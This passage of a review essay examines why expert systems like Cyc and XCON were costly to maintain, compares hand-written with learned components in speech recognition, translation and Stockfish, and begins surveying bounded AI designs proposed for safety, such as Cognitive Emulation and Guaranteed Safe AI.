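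The original plan was a series of ten-year efforts, each requiring 200 to 1,000 person-years. Staff would first write the basic knowledge by hand, which Lenat compared to priming a pump. Later stages would let the program understand language and then gather knowledge with less human help.

Many common-sense statements are true only in some contexts. In a physics exercise that ignores air, all objects fall at the same rate, but in a kitchen, a feather falls more slowly than a spoon. Cyc keeps such statements in separate microtheories, which are sets of statements that share assumptions and hold in one context. Each microtheory can be consistent even if it contradicts another. This addresses part of the problem of hidden interactions, because the author states the context explicitly. But someone still has to choose the right microtheory for each statement and each question.

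Cyc's foundations also needed rebuilding. Yuret explains that early Cyc was split between one language chosen for speed and another for expressiveness, because its designers had not separated the two needs at the start.

The figures usually quoted for Cyc's size are about a million rules and assertions in 1994 and 24.5 million in 2017, after well over 1,000 person-years of work. These are the developers' totals and estimates, not independent measurements. Dividing 24.5 million by 1,000 person-years gives about 12 statements per working hour. Nobody could write and test general rules that quickly, so most of the statements must have been simple facts, or ones that a program imported or generated. The average is therefore a poor estimate of how long it took to write a rule that required thought.

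Cycorp sold Cyc mainly as a component for particular applications. The Cleveland Clinic, for example, used it to turn researchers' questions about patients into database queries. But Cyc did not become the common foundation for other companies' software that Lenat had wanted. Critics such as the machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos regard it as a failure, because the supply of facts to write down never ends and the program did not learn to gather them by itself. Lenat defended the project until his death in 2023, and by then he was arguing for combining it with language models.

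### Whether knowledge became cheaper as the base grew

Lenat expected new knowledge to become easier to add as Cyc grew, since each statement could build on earlier ones. The DARPA crisis test gives this some support. A team led by Teknowledge used the full Cyc knowledge base, while a rival team led by SAIC, which included SRI, used Cyc's general ontology and several smaller knowledge bases. Teknowledge's system answered more questions and got a higher proportion right overall. On the questions they answered, the two systems scored about the same in the first round, but Teknowledge's led by about ten percentage points after the organisers changed the scenario, which is when broad knowledge should help most. The teams also differed in their staff and software, so Cyc may not explain the whole gap.

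Halo, by contrast, gave no evidence that a large existing knowledge base makes new knowledge cheaper to encode. Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times the size of either rival's, but the participants' estimate of about $10,000 per page applied to all three teams, including Ontoprise, which had started from nothing. Cycorp could not show any measurable benefit from the extra knowledge. It did slightly better than the others on questions that needed detailed answers, but SRI won the section designed to require some common sense. Cycorp's score was low partly because its method for multiple-choice questions sometimes gave several answers, which earned no marks. That affects the comparison of scores but does not explain why the encoding was no cheaper.

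Two teams in the DARPA test of finding routes around obstacles disagreed about the effect of increasing coverage. George Mason University's team increased the share of problems it attempted from 47.5 to 80 percent with almost no loss of accuracy, and saw no reason why accuracy should fall. The University of Southern California's team, which had attempted every problem, thought the work became disproportionately harder as coverage grew, because new knowledge interacts with old. For example, adding knowledge about clearing mines changes how a program must plan a river crossing. If that is generally true, reuse makes each new statement easier to write, but interactions make it harder to check.

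There isn't enough evidence to say which effect was larger in Cyc. A proper test would have similar staff add the same new subject to a small knowledge base and a large one, and record how many hours they took to reach a given score on unseen questions. The DARPA studies measured growth and reuse, and Halo's biology experiment varied the hours but not the size of the starting knowledge base.

For a bounded architecture, the amount of knowledge to be written down matters more than whether Lenat was right. At Halo's rates of 8 to 14 hours per page, a 20-page set of operating limits would take 160 to 280 hours to encode, which is feasible even if encoding never gets faster. But an encoding that gets a quarter of new questions wrong would not be good enough for safety limits, and Halo's figures suggest that each further percentage point of accuracy would take far more work. If the limits also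 depend on common sense, such as what counts as damage, whoever writes them faces a smaller version of the problem Cyc was meant to solve.

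## Surveys of why companies abandoned or kept their expert systems

XCON was expensive to write and update, but it was still worth keeping for DEC. Many other companies abandoned their expert systems, and the best evidence on why comes from a telephone survey, *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995). Gill used a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications, located an important subset of them by telephone, and collected detailed information on each one. Companies had built these systems in the early and mid-1980s.

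Most of the catalogued systems fell into disuse between 1987 and 1992, while about a third continued to thrive. If the losses were spread evenly, about 13 percent of the original systems went out of use each year. Because the catalogue dates from before the losses, Gill could count failures that a search for working systems would have missed. Even so, the true survival rate may be lower than a third, because companies were more likely to publicise systems they were proud of, and a system whose developers had left was presumably harder to trace. Companies replace ordinary business software too, so it would help to know how much of it from the same years was still running in 1992.

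Gill concluded that these systems were short-lived mainly for managerial reasons, not because they failed to meet technical or economic objectives. Users did not accept the system, the company could not keep its developers, the move from development to maintenance went badly, or the company's priorities changed.

### Which failures the survey could see

The usual explanation is more technical. In Software Memories' *AI memories*, an analyst who dealt with the vendors in the 1980s blames rules that were hard to debug and maintain, systems that couldn't benefit from data, and the assumption that experts already had the necessary rules in their heads.

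Part of this conflict comes from which systems each side has in mind. The catalogue included only projects that worked well enough to count as commercial applications, so Gill's sample left out those that had failed as prototypes. The same applies when O'Keefe and Preece say, in *The Development, Validation and Implementation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, that such systems rarely fail for technical reasons, because they are discussing how to introduce a system into an organisation. Elsewhere in the paper they list acquiring, representing and validating knowledge among the obstacles to success, and say that some small systems fail early because they can't handle important variations of their task.

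Tool vendors' financial troubles may also have led companies to abandon their systems. Johnson, Hewett and colleagues (1988), in *Expert systems—the second wave*, report that even the four start-ups that had led the American industry lost money in 1987–88 and cut staff. A company whose system depended on one of these suppliers had to pay to move it or abandon it. Managers who abandoned a system for this reason could truthfully have cited a change of priorities.

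### When the developer leaves

Any program becomes harder to maintain when the person who wrote it leaves. How much harder depends on how quickly someone else can learn to change it, so a developer's departure, though a managerial cause, is hard to separate from the technology.

Hidden interactions like those in XCON slow newcomers down. *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* (Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen, 2002) points out that a maintainer may have to retest the whole program after each small change. Experts also see the same job differently, so a rule base that one expert helped write may become inconsistent when another takes over.

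A commenter on the Software Memories post, who had worked on bringing XCON into DEC, gives an example of what a newcomer might have to discover. The commenter recalls that new rules sent the program into loops that took hours to diagnose. To control this, the rules all depended on a shared counter called T and increased it as they ran, which in effect made them fire in a fixed order. This is one person's memory of events long past, but if it is right, a maintainer who didn't know about T could easily have broken the program.

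The risk was greatest where only one person understood the rules. Nurminen and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Guimaraes, Yoon and Clevenson of 130 expert systems at the chemical company DuPont, most of them very small and built by one developer. Training a new maintainer at DEC took about a year. If a successor at a smaller company needed half that time, nobody would revise the rules for six months. In a domain that changed as fast as DEC's, about a quarter of the rules would need attention by then.

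A manager might tell an interviewer that an expert system fell out of use because its developer left, while an engineer at the same company might say that nobody could maintain the rules. Both could be right. To separate the two causes, a researcher would have to compare how often expert systems and ordinary programs of similar size survived the loss of their developers.

Weitz (1990), in *Managing Expert Systems*, advised companies to decide at the feasibility stage who would own a system throughout its life and how they would update it. A program that diagnoses faults in a large machine, for example, needs frequent revision as new models appear, part numbers change and ageing machines develop new faults. At one firm Millett and Powell studied in 1996, a shortage of resources for maintenance was one of the main causes of failure.

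A company can keep a successful expert system and still lose the people who understand it. Eli Lilly's fermentation program called in its expert, Phil, or an assistant whenever it found a problem with a tank or could not reach a clear result. Phil retired in 1993, and Gaines quotes the plant's engineers as saying that many of its other experienced staff retired too. Preserving the knowledge of people like Phil was one reason to build expert systems, but with fewer of them at the plant, there was less chance that somebody would notice when a rule had become wrong. This matters for proposals to build AI from readable parts so that people can oversee it, because an auditor has to know the subject well enough to tell when the system is wrong.

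### Users who wanted control

The other causes on Gill's list have less to do with how easy the rules were to change. *Expert Systems Usage* (Gill, 1996) used data on systems from the same period to test whether their effect on people's jobs predicted how long people used them. Research on job design suggests that workers are more motivated when a change gives them more control over a task or makes it less routine. The results agreed with this and were statistically significant. A system could therefore give good advice and still fall out of use because it made the job worse.

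O'Keefe and Preece similarly write that systems which imposed a way of making decisions often failed because users looked for a way around it.

Nurminen and colleagues saw this in some of the eight systems they had helped to develop at Nokia, beginning between 1986 and 1990.

| System | Task | What became of it by about 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| NICAD | Designing boiler plants and other complex structures | A spin-off company continued it |
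| RFT | Designing radio circuits for phones | The graphical interface survived, but the design rules were too hard to maintain |
| Nokia Planner | Planning projects | It became mainly a visual tool, and a spin-off company took it over |
| CabCon | Designing cables | Limited, mostly experimental use ended in 1996 |
| DXCON | Configuring telephone exchanges | Use ended in about 1997 |
| DMG | Diagnosing faults in radio links | Use ended in about 1992 |
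| DXLib | Finding information in technical documents | Still in use |
| MATIAS | Assessing farm loans | Probably still in use |

Nokia Planner could schedule tasks automatically to finish a project as soon as possible, but most users preferred to move the tasks around themselves. CabCon's rules could not produce a wide enough range of cables, and its designs were awkward to correct by hand because it had no graphical interface. DXCON configured several hundred exchange deliveries and fell out of use because fixed telephone exchanges became less important to Nokia.

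The table also shows that a system can survive without its rules. In almost all of the eight cases, the developers automated less than they had planned, and they cut back the AI parts as conventional software took over. This may also have happened to some of the third of systems that Gill found thriving. NICAD kept its explicit knowledge, but in a more structured form than a list of if-then rules. Each plant component had attributes, such as position and material, linked by formulas so that changing one value updated the others, as in a spreadsheet.

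Nurminen and colleagues concluded that if-then rules were a poor way to represent engineering knowledge. Their evidence is detailed but comes from one company's most influential systems, described by people who built them.

Studies of organisational causes sometimes disagree. According to Nurminen and colleagues, Duchessi and O'Keefe (1995) compared six cases and found that management support contributed to success, but the much larger DuPont study did not support this finding. The DuPont study also did not confirm that the difficulty of the problem mattered. The evidence is stronger for some managerial causes than for others.

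### What other surveys counted

Other surveys from the period give a more positive picture, largely because of whom or what they counted. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found 440 systems described in publications and concluded that few areas of business were untouched by them. Some of the systems had cut the time for a task from days to minutes or seconds. But people tend to write about a system when it works and have little reason to publish again when the company stops using it. If these systems lasted no longer than the ones Gill studied, about 290 of the 440 would have gone out of use within five years, and a count of publications would not show it.

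*Expert Systems in Production and Operations Management* reports a survey of 74 knowledge engineers at private organisations, who rated the issues that affected successful implementation, the benefits, and their dealings with users. These respondents knew the systems well, but they were judging their own work, and users might have described the same dealings differently. The survey also probably missed companies that had given up on expert systems and no longer employed knowledge engineers. Byrd (1992), in *Implementation and Use of Expert Systems in Organizations*, asked similar respondents much the same questions, so agreement between the two surveys would not remove the bias.

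*The use of expert systems in business transformation* describes a British survey of organisations in general, which made very little use of expert systems and often gave them routine roles. An earlier British survey by d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that the systems in operation were relatively simple in form and scope. These results are compatible with the 440 published systems, since even several hundred successes would be few compared with the number of companies that might have used one.

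### Where hand-written rules survive

Hand-written rules still do a lot of routine work in tax software, benefits eligibility checks, product configuration, fraud screening and clinical alerts, but few people call these programs expert systems. The change of name began early. O'Keefe and Preece note that when two makers of expert-system shells merged to form Trinzic, the press release did not mention expert systems. By 2000, according to Gaines, the technology had become part of ordinary business software under the name "business rules". Companies used these rules to encode their own procedure manuals and outside texts such as tax and building codes. A survey that asked only about "expert systems" could easily have missed these programs.

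MATIAS, the farm-loan program, shows why such texts suit rules. Of the eight Nokia systems, it was the only one that both went into use and relied successfully on if-then rules. Most of its knowledge already existed in documents about loan policies and state subsidies, so its developers did not have to get an expert to describe a skill the expert had never put into words.

Official rules also tend to keep the same vocabulary when their details change. If a household qualifies for a benefit when its monthly income is below the limit for its size, and the government raises that limit, a maintainer changes a number in a table. "Household", "income" and "size" usually keep their meanings. At DEC, by contrast, a new cabinet could bring new parts and constraints that required new rules. Maintainers can also learn from the published text that a change is coming, and auditors can use it to check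 that the program has the right limit, though it may not explain why that limit was chosen.

A large rule base is hard to manage even when it encodes an authoritative text. MATIAS needed a few thousand rules to encode its documents, and Nurminen and colleagues report the usual difficulties in checking and maintaining them. Somebody has to pay for that work, and a tax-software company has an obvious reason to do so, because customers won't buy a program that uses last year's rates.

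Some surviving uses lack one or more of these advantages. Clinical alerts can draw on published guidelines, and configurators on the manufacturer's own specifications, although new products keep adding to their vocabulary. Fraud screening has no official text that lists the tricks criminals will try next, and its rules go out of date when criminals adapt. Banks can justify the cost of updating them because missed fraud loses money. A paid maintainer is therefore the most common condition across these domains, and a stable vocabulary and an authoritative text reduce the maintainer's work.

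In a small system, the people who do the work may be able to write the rules themselves. An article in Datamation, from the days of Palm handheld computers, describes a boat manufacturer whose staff had trouble reprogramming a robotic production line when they switched to a different boat. The production managers worked out questions and answers in meetings, and an administrative assistant typed them into a tool for systems of no more than 500 rules. The account comes from the suppliers, so the benefits may be overstated, but the company did not need a specialist in rule languages to write the content.

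An expert system's survival also depends on what happens to cases its rules do not settle. O'Keefe and Preece cite loan approval as a very successful use, because a program can check that an application is consistent, reject the clearly unsuitable ones, perhaps grant the obvious ones, and pass the rest to an expert. If 80 percent of 1,000 applications are routine, the expert reads only 200. This works only if the program can identify the cases to pass on. It can easily detect a missing document or an income near the limit, but it will treat an application as routine if it meets every written condition and is unsuitable for a reason nobody wrote down.

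## Comparisons of hand-built systems with learned ones

A program that learned from thousands of past loans might spot an unsuitable applicant for a reason nobody had written down. In speech recognition, machine translation and chess, developers spent decades trying both hand-written knowledge and learning, and learned components eventually replaced most of the hand-written knowledge. Developers can measure the difference in performance precisely only in chess, because two versions of a program can play each other tens of thousands of times.

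### Speech recognition

In 1971 DARPA set a five-year goal of building programs that could understand connected speech with a 1,000-word vocabulary, misunderstand fewer than 10 percent of sentences, and use about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues) reports the final 1976 scores of four systems that relied mainly on hand-written knowledge.

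| System | Sentences misunderstood | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 9% (26% with a looser grammar) | 85 |
| HWIM | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | 76% | 92 |

Only Harpy and Hearsay-II, both from Carnegie Mellon, were given the same test. HWIM's task was harder because its grammar allowed an average of 196 words at each point in a sentence, compared with 33 for Harpy's.

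Hearsay-II was built much like an expert system. Independent modules handled syllables, words, phrases and so on. Each had a condition and an action, and they communicated only by posting hypotheses in a shared database called the blackboard. Harpy's developers instead compiled its vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation rules into a single network of 15,000 nodes, in which every path was a permitted sentence. Harpy worked through a recording one segment of sound at a time and kept every path that scored close to the best one. This method, called beam search, typically matched only about 3 percent of the nodes.

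Erman and colleagues attributed Harpy's lead to three things: it could keep doubtful paths for longer, it had better rules for how words run together, and its developers had tuned it more. So hand-written knowledge could meet DARPA's goal on a narrow task if the program also searched widely.

Dragon, Harpy's statistical predecessor at Carnegie Mellon, treated speech as a hidden Markov process, a chain of unseen states that produce sounds with certain probabilities. According to *The Harpy speech recognition system*, Harpy kept Dragon's kind of network but dropped the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, calls Dragon clearly the best recogniser in the programme and Harpy the best of the rest. He gives no scores, and he had hired Dragon's developers at IBM.

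Jelinek's group at IBM estimated its probabilities from data. Given a recording A, its recogniser looked for the sequence of words W with the highest value of

P(A | W) × P(W).

The first factor is the chance of those sounds given the words, and the second is the chance that someone would say those words. Suppose a recording fits "till Bob" better than "tell Bob" by 6 to 4, but "tell Bob" is 20 times as common in text. The product of the two factors then favours "tell Bob" by about 13 to 1, and no grammar rule is needed.

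To estimate P(W), the group counted how often each word followed the two before it in a collection of IBM correspondence. Many valid three-word sequences never occurred there, and a plain count would give them a probability of zero, so the recogniser would always get them wrong. This is a coverage gap like those in a rule base. To fill it, the group mixed in the word's frequency after the previous word alone and its overall frequency. If those are 0.02 and 0.001, and the three estimates have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, an unseen sequence gets 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0061. This estimate is crude, but because it is above zero, the recogniser can still choose the right words.

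People still supplied some of the structure, including a dictionary of pronunciations. One of IBM's linguists promised to "just make a little grammar" for the recogniser but never did. The group hoped that part-of-speech information would improve its predictions, but it did not. *Acoustic Markov Models Used in the Tangora Speech Recognition System* (Bahl, Brown and colleagues, 1988) reported a 20,000-word vocabulary with only about 20 minutes of training speech from each user. Tangora's users had to pause between words, whereas Harpy accepted connected speech. IBM had attended DARPA's meetings without competing, so there is no direct comparison between the two systems.

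Later systems had far more data and computing power. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) describes training on thousands of hours of speech and trillions of words of text. It is therefore hard to say how much of the improvement came from learning itself and how much from the extra data and computing power, but hand-written rules had no comparable way to use them.

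Erman and colleagues expected Harpy's single network to run into difficulty as tasks required more complex knowledge, but Huang and colleagues trace a successful line from Dragon and Harpy to the later Sphinx systems, all of which optimised every level of the problem together. (Huang's colleagues Baker and Reddy helped create that line, so the account is not neutral.) Hearsay-II's results suggest why joint optimisation helped. Its first pass proposed only about 75 percent of the words spoken, and it ranked each correct word about fourth or fifth among some 20 competitors. A module that passes on only its top-ranked hypothesis can therefore discard the right answer before the grammar can be used to recover it. Designers of bounded architectures face the same risk when they keep the messages between modules short and readable.

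### Machine translation

The IBM group began work on translation in 1987, and none of its members spoke French. They used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, in English and French, and the same formula as before. For a French sentence F, the program searched for the English sentence E with the highest P(F | E) × P(E). If "the cat black" and "the black cat" match the French words equally well, the second has a higher P(E), based on counts from English text, so nobody has to write a rule about where adjectives go.

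In 1988 a conference reviewer rejected the first results from Jelinek's group, remarking that "the crude force of computers is not science." By 2009, Jelinek described the statistical approach as clearly dominant in both translation and speech, with linguists' knowledge added where it fitted. He gives no scores for rival translation systems, so his account is direct evidence that researchers adopted the method but only indirect evidence that it translated better. *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011) points out that the study of language had swung between theory and data every couple of decades, and asks whether theory would return in the 2010s. Researchers instead turned to neural networks, which learned even more from data.

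The program needed no knowledge engineers for French because parliament's translators had already done the work for another purpose. When suitable data did not exist, IBM paid for it. The company commissioned Lancaster University to mark the grammatical structure of a large collection of English sentences, and preferred intelligent native speakers to linguists as annotators. Jelinek's group wanted quantity above all and expected the annotators' mistakes to cancel out. Learning therefore still required some manual encoding, but the work took less expertise, and a single wrong example did less harm than a single wrong rule.

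### Stockfish

Computer chess first moved away from human knowledge with little learning. Sutton (2019) recalls in *The Bitter Lesson* that the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search and special hardware, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Learning later took over another part of the job, as in the open-source engine Stockfish.

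Stockfish looks ahead through legal moves and scores the positions it reaches. It assumes that both players will choose their best moves. Its search method, alpha-beta, saves time by ignoring lines that cannot affect the choice. Suppose one move guarantees the engine a half-pawn lead. If one reply to a second move would leave it a pawn behind, it can reject the second move without checking the remaining replies.

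For years, the chess engine Stockfish scored positions with a hand-written formula. *Evolution of a Chess Fish*, an introduction for players, lists material, king safety and pawn structure as typical components. In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network, called NNUE, that could calculate the score instead, but they kept the search through possible moves.

| Date | Change | Measured effect in Elo points |
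|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Developers add the network as an option | +93 and +89 over the hand-written formula |
| September 2020 | Stockfish 12 uses the network by default | About +130 over Stockfish 11 |
| July 2023 | Developers delete the hand-written formula | About −2 |
| January 2026 | Stockfish 18 adds network inputs for threatened pieces and refines the search | Up to +46 over Stockfish 17 |
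| September 2026 | Stockfish 19 adds inputs for pairs of pawns and improves training | Up to +44 over Stockfish 18 |

Elo points measure playing strength. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that in the first test, of 60,000 fast games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, scoring 63 percent of the available points. The second test, with more time and more processors, gave almost the same result. The estimate of 130 Elo points in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* also includes the effect of other changes made since the previous release.

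Copeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the neural-network version of Stockfish ran at about half the speed of the older version. It was still stronger, because it evaluated each position more accurately, which more than made up for examining fewer of them. It could run on ordinary processors because a typical move changes only part of the network's calculation, and the engine can reuse the rest.

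The gap then widened. In *Comparison between SF 16 NNUE and SF 16 HCE*, Pohl (2025) ran 14,000 games with Stockfish 16's hand-written formula and rated it 295 points below the same release with the network. Stockfish's documentation, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, puts the difference at about 250. A reply to Pohl objects that developers had by then tuned the search to suit the network, which put the formula at a disadvantage. This is a hidden interaction, since the program ran with either evaluation but the formula's strength depended on how the search was tuned.

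By 2023 the formula made up about a quarter of Stockfish's code. Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* explains that the formula was by then used only to score positions that one side had nearly won, where its speed mattered more than its errors. Removing it weakened Stockfish by about two rating points, which the developers accepted to avoid maintaining it. They later used a second, smaller network for such positions, but retired it because it played some of them badly, according to the release notes for Stockfish 19.

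Stockfish lost some readability when the formula was removed. In a forum discussion, *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (2023), one contributor argued that the formula's terms matched ideas players already used, and that grandmasters found it useful to compare its scores with the network's. Stockfish can still show the sequence of moves it expects, but it can no longer divide the final score into amounts for king safety and pawn structure. By Pohl's measurement, keeping that breakdown would have made Stockfish nearly 300 points weaker. The readable version would still have been far stronger than any human player, so whether the difference matters depends on what the program is used for.

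The first network also learned from less data. It was trained on millions of positions scored by searching ahead, whereas Stockfish 19's developers used hundreds of billions, rescored by a network from the rival engine Leela Chess Zero. But people still design the inputs and refine the search. They can do so with little effort because they can use automated games to test whether each change helps, even if nobody can predict how it will interact with the rest of the program. XCON's maintainers had no comparable test, and learned of many errors only when staff at the assembly plant complained.

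### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, draws a general lesson from these cases and similar ones in Go and computer vision. Researchers build their knowledge of a domain into a system, and this helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a more general method overtakes theirs because it can use computing power that has since become affordable. Sutton thinks search and learning are the two kinds of method that can keep using more computation in this way. He calls the lesson "bitter" because researchers wanted their own understanding to make the difference.

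Sutton accepts that knowledge and computation need not conflict in principle. But he argues that in practice they compete for researchers' time, and that hand-written knowledge complicates a program in ways that make general methods harder to apply.

The amount of work required explains why the pattern should recur. Natural domains such as speech and images seem to contain an endless series of increasingly rare features. A few common features cover most cases, but each further reduction in errors requires many more, which either a person or a computer has to find.

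Suppose that a system covering 100 patterns gets 1 percent of cases wrong, and that one covering 1,000 gets 0.1 percent wrong. If an expert needs two hours to write the rule for each pattern, reducing the error rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent raises the total from 200 hours to 2,000. A learning program may need ten times as much computation for the same improvement. But if computation per dollar doubles every 12 to 18 months, the rate that Huang and colleagues give for Moore's law, the larger computation will cost as much in about three to five years as the smaller one does now. The expert's hours do not get cheaper, and each new rule may need checking against the old ones.

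Project Halo's biology scores are consistent with this account, because each later percentage point took many more hours than the early ones. Neural networks also tend to need their data and computation multiplied at each step to keep reducing error steadily. On this account, expert systems were a sensible choice in the 1980s, when computation was expensive, and became a poor one for open-ended tasks as computation got cheaper.

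### Why perception resists readable rules

Readability may be an obstacle as well as cost. A rule is readable when its conditions mean something to a person, as "gram-negative" does to a physician. A camera supplies only numbers, about 25 million of them for a colour photograph of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, and a program that counts palm trees has to identify the trees from those numbers. Most of the numbers change if the camera moves slightly or the sun goes in, even though the trees stay the same. No small set of pixels is enough to identify a tree, so any accurate procedure has to combine a huge number of weak clues. Someone could print that procedure as rules, but a reader would be no better able to judge them than the weights of a neural network.

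Most expert systems avoided this problem by leaving perception to people. MYCIN's users looked through the microscope and typed in what they saw, and R1 received its orders as lists of parts.

Harpy is a partial counterexample, since it turned sound into sentences with mostly hand-written knowledge. But its vocabulary was small, its grammar was restricted, and its developers tuned it with about 20 recorded sentences from each speaker. Early vision programs also used hand-designed methods to find edges and other features, and these worked for some purposes before neural networks overtook them. So people can write programs for some perceptual tasks by hand. The argument is more convincing as a claim that accurate perception of varied scenes will not take the form of rules a person can check. It also doesn't count against readable rules that take the output of perception, such as "gram-negative,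 rod", as their input.

### Where these arguments stop

The cost argument depends on a domain having a long tail of rare features, but some domains have written limits instead. Tax and benefits rules are already set out in law, so software doesn't have to learn them from examples. When a new income limit takes effect, there are no past decisions under it to learn from.

Learning also needs enough examples. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports work by Jiayuan Mao on questions such as whether the rubber object in a picture is behind the green one. A neural network alone needed 700,000 examples to reach 99 percent accuracy. Mao's system, which used a network to recognise the objects and a hand-written procedure to reason about their positions, needed a tenth as many. With 7,000 examples it reached 92 percent. These scenes contained simple objects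 with clear relations, which suits the method. But where examples are hard to collect, correct hand-written structure can greatly reduce the number needed.

The arguments also do not count against every hand-written component. Alpha-beta is an explicit algorithm, and Sutton counts search among the successful methods because it benefits directly from faster computers. The rules of chess are short, complete and stable, so Stockfish gains nothing by learning them. Beam search remained the usual search method in speech recognition for decades, and when neural networks improved the matching of sounds after about 2010, developers attached them to the existing Markov models. Even the vision networks that Sutton praises have built-in convolution, which applies the same operation across the whole image.

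Learned components mostly replaced the hand-built parts that had to describe an open-ended world in detail, such as how a phoneme sounds, how French corresponds to English, or what makes a chess position good. The hand-built parts that remain are mostly procedures that do not grow as people find more exceptions in the domain. Stockfish's search fits this pattern less well because it contains many refinements that people developed for chess, although those refinements also have to pass tests in actual games.

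### Marcus, Sutton and hybrids

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is one of the best-known advocates of neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. The argument for combining them is that they can make up for each other's weaknesses. Networks learn from messy data but can invent things and become unreliable outside their training data, while symbolic programs apply general knowledge to new situations in steps that people can follow. Marcus thinks that researchers have explored only a tiny part of the possible combinations and that events are now settling the argument in his favour. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, most members who replied doubted that neural networks alone would reach human-level intelligence, though the survey only measured opinions. Some of the failures described in Scientific American's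 article, such as six-fingered hands in generated pictures, may reflect the networks of the time more than any permanent limit.

Sutton answered in the same article that the bitter lesson still applies, and that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake." Critics cite Stockfish, which pairs a neural network with an explicit tree of legal moves. But Stockfish also fits Sutton's view, because the tree is used for search and the developers deleted the program's hand-written chess knowledge. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "symbolic" means. Stockfish is evidence for hybrids if the word means an exact procedure that can use more computation, but the history of speech recognition and chess supports Sutton if it means writing down what experts know about an open-ended subject, as Cyc's staff did.

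The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling takes the more practical position that symbols should be used only where they help. Rules let a program carry knowledge from one situation to another, but they lose accuracy in subjects full of exceptions. For example, "People love their children" is a useful generalisation that is sometimes false. To find out where a readable part helps, researchers have to run the system with and without it, and Pohl's test shows that they need to retune the rest of the system each time to make the comparison fair.

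## The case for bounded designs and the objection that they repeat expert systems

Kaelbling judges a readable part by whether it helps the system perform. People who propose bounded architectures for safety would instead give up some performance to know what a system can do before they run it. The main proposals, published between 2019 and 2025, try to do this in quite different ways, and the objection that they repeat expert systems is much stronger against some than others.

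### Cognitive Emulation

Conjecture wanted AI systems to solve problems the way people do, so that a chess program, for example, would play well for the same reasons as a good human player. In its 2023 proposal, it used "Magic" to mean any computation that works without anyone knowing how, which includes most machine learning and much human intuition. Conjecture accepted that useful systems would need some Magic, but wanted developers to use as little as possible and to keep track of where they used it and why.

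The proposal compares this to the programming language Rust, which by default prevents programs from using memory unsafely. A programmer who needs to bypass that protection must mark the section of code "unsafe", so reviewers know where to look. Conjecture wanted developers to mark learned components in the same way.

The other half of the idea was to keep the system's abilities at roughly human level. Laws and workplaces are designed for people, so they might also cope with an AI that has human limits. Under a test Conjecture suggested, it should be possible to replace the people in any scheme with emulations without drastically changing how the scheme behaves. One early reader doubted that existing institutions were such a good model, since companies run by humans were already racing to build dangerous AI. Another replied that food and medicine are at least much safer than they were in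 Victorian times.

Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes the design in more detail. Developers would assemble a system from components, train language models for specific tasks and use them sparingly. Users could read each workflow, see where it went wrong and edit it. A person would stay in the loop, and the company would build up a library of reliable routines for human-level tasks.

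By the end of 2024 the company was calling its work "cognitive software". *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) set out five phases, starting with a hosting platform and a new programming language and ending with Cognitive Emulation itself. Its most speculative idea, for the learned components, was an "empty" language model that would learn patterns of language and reasoning but no facts. Developers would then add facts one at a time, check what the model had generalised from each, and undo any addition that had unwanted effects. This would let them say what knowledge a learned component contained, which nobody can do for an ordinary language model. Leahy and Alfour said a true empty model was too expensive for them to develop.

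### Services, agencies and supervised steps

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) starts from the observation that companies build AI systems for particular tasks, such as translating text or designing a circuit, and increasingly automate the work of building them. Drexler argued that this process could eventually supply any service people wanted, including the development of new services, without anyone creating a single agent with goals of its own. He called the result comprehensive AI services. Each service would have a defined task and limited time and computing power.

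Drexler argued that people can control services built on opaque algorithms as long as they know what each service is for, what information it receives and what it produces, so he didn't require the services' internal workings to be readable. For example, an airline can know that a translation network has no access to its booking system without understanding the network's weights.

*The Open Agency Model* (2023), also by Drexler, applies the same thinking to large, open-ended projects. Some AI systems propose plans, others criticise them, people choose one, and other systems carry out its parts. Suppose a city wants to reduce flooding. One model might propose a barrier and another restoring wetlands, while separate models look for flaws in each plan. City officials would read the plans and criticisms before choosing, and the system that later scheduled the construction would play no part in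 that choice.

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, emphasised individual steps of reasoning. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun contrasted two ways of getting a machine to do a task. Developers can reward whatever produces good results, or they can break the task into steps that people understand and check that each step is sound. For a question such as whether a drug helps with migraine, the steps might be to find the trials, extract the number of patients from each, judge how well the researchers ran each trial, and combine the results. A language model can do each step, and a person can inspect any of them.

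The second approach matters most when results are slow or easy to fake. If a model recommends a thirty-year investment plan, nobody can wait thirty years to find out whether to reward it. Conjecture listed Ought among the organisations with similar ideas, and *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* also says Cognitive Emulation is reminiscent of supervising the process.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues made the most formal of these proposals in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want AI systems to come with a proof of safety, in roughly the way an engineer calculates that a bridge will carry its load. The proof has three ingredients:

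- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including how uncertain those effects are.
- The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier is a program that produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

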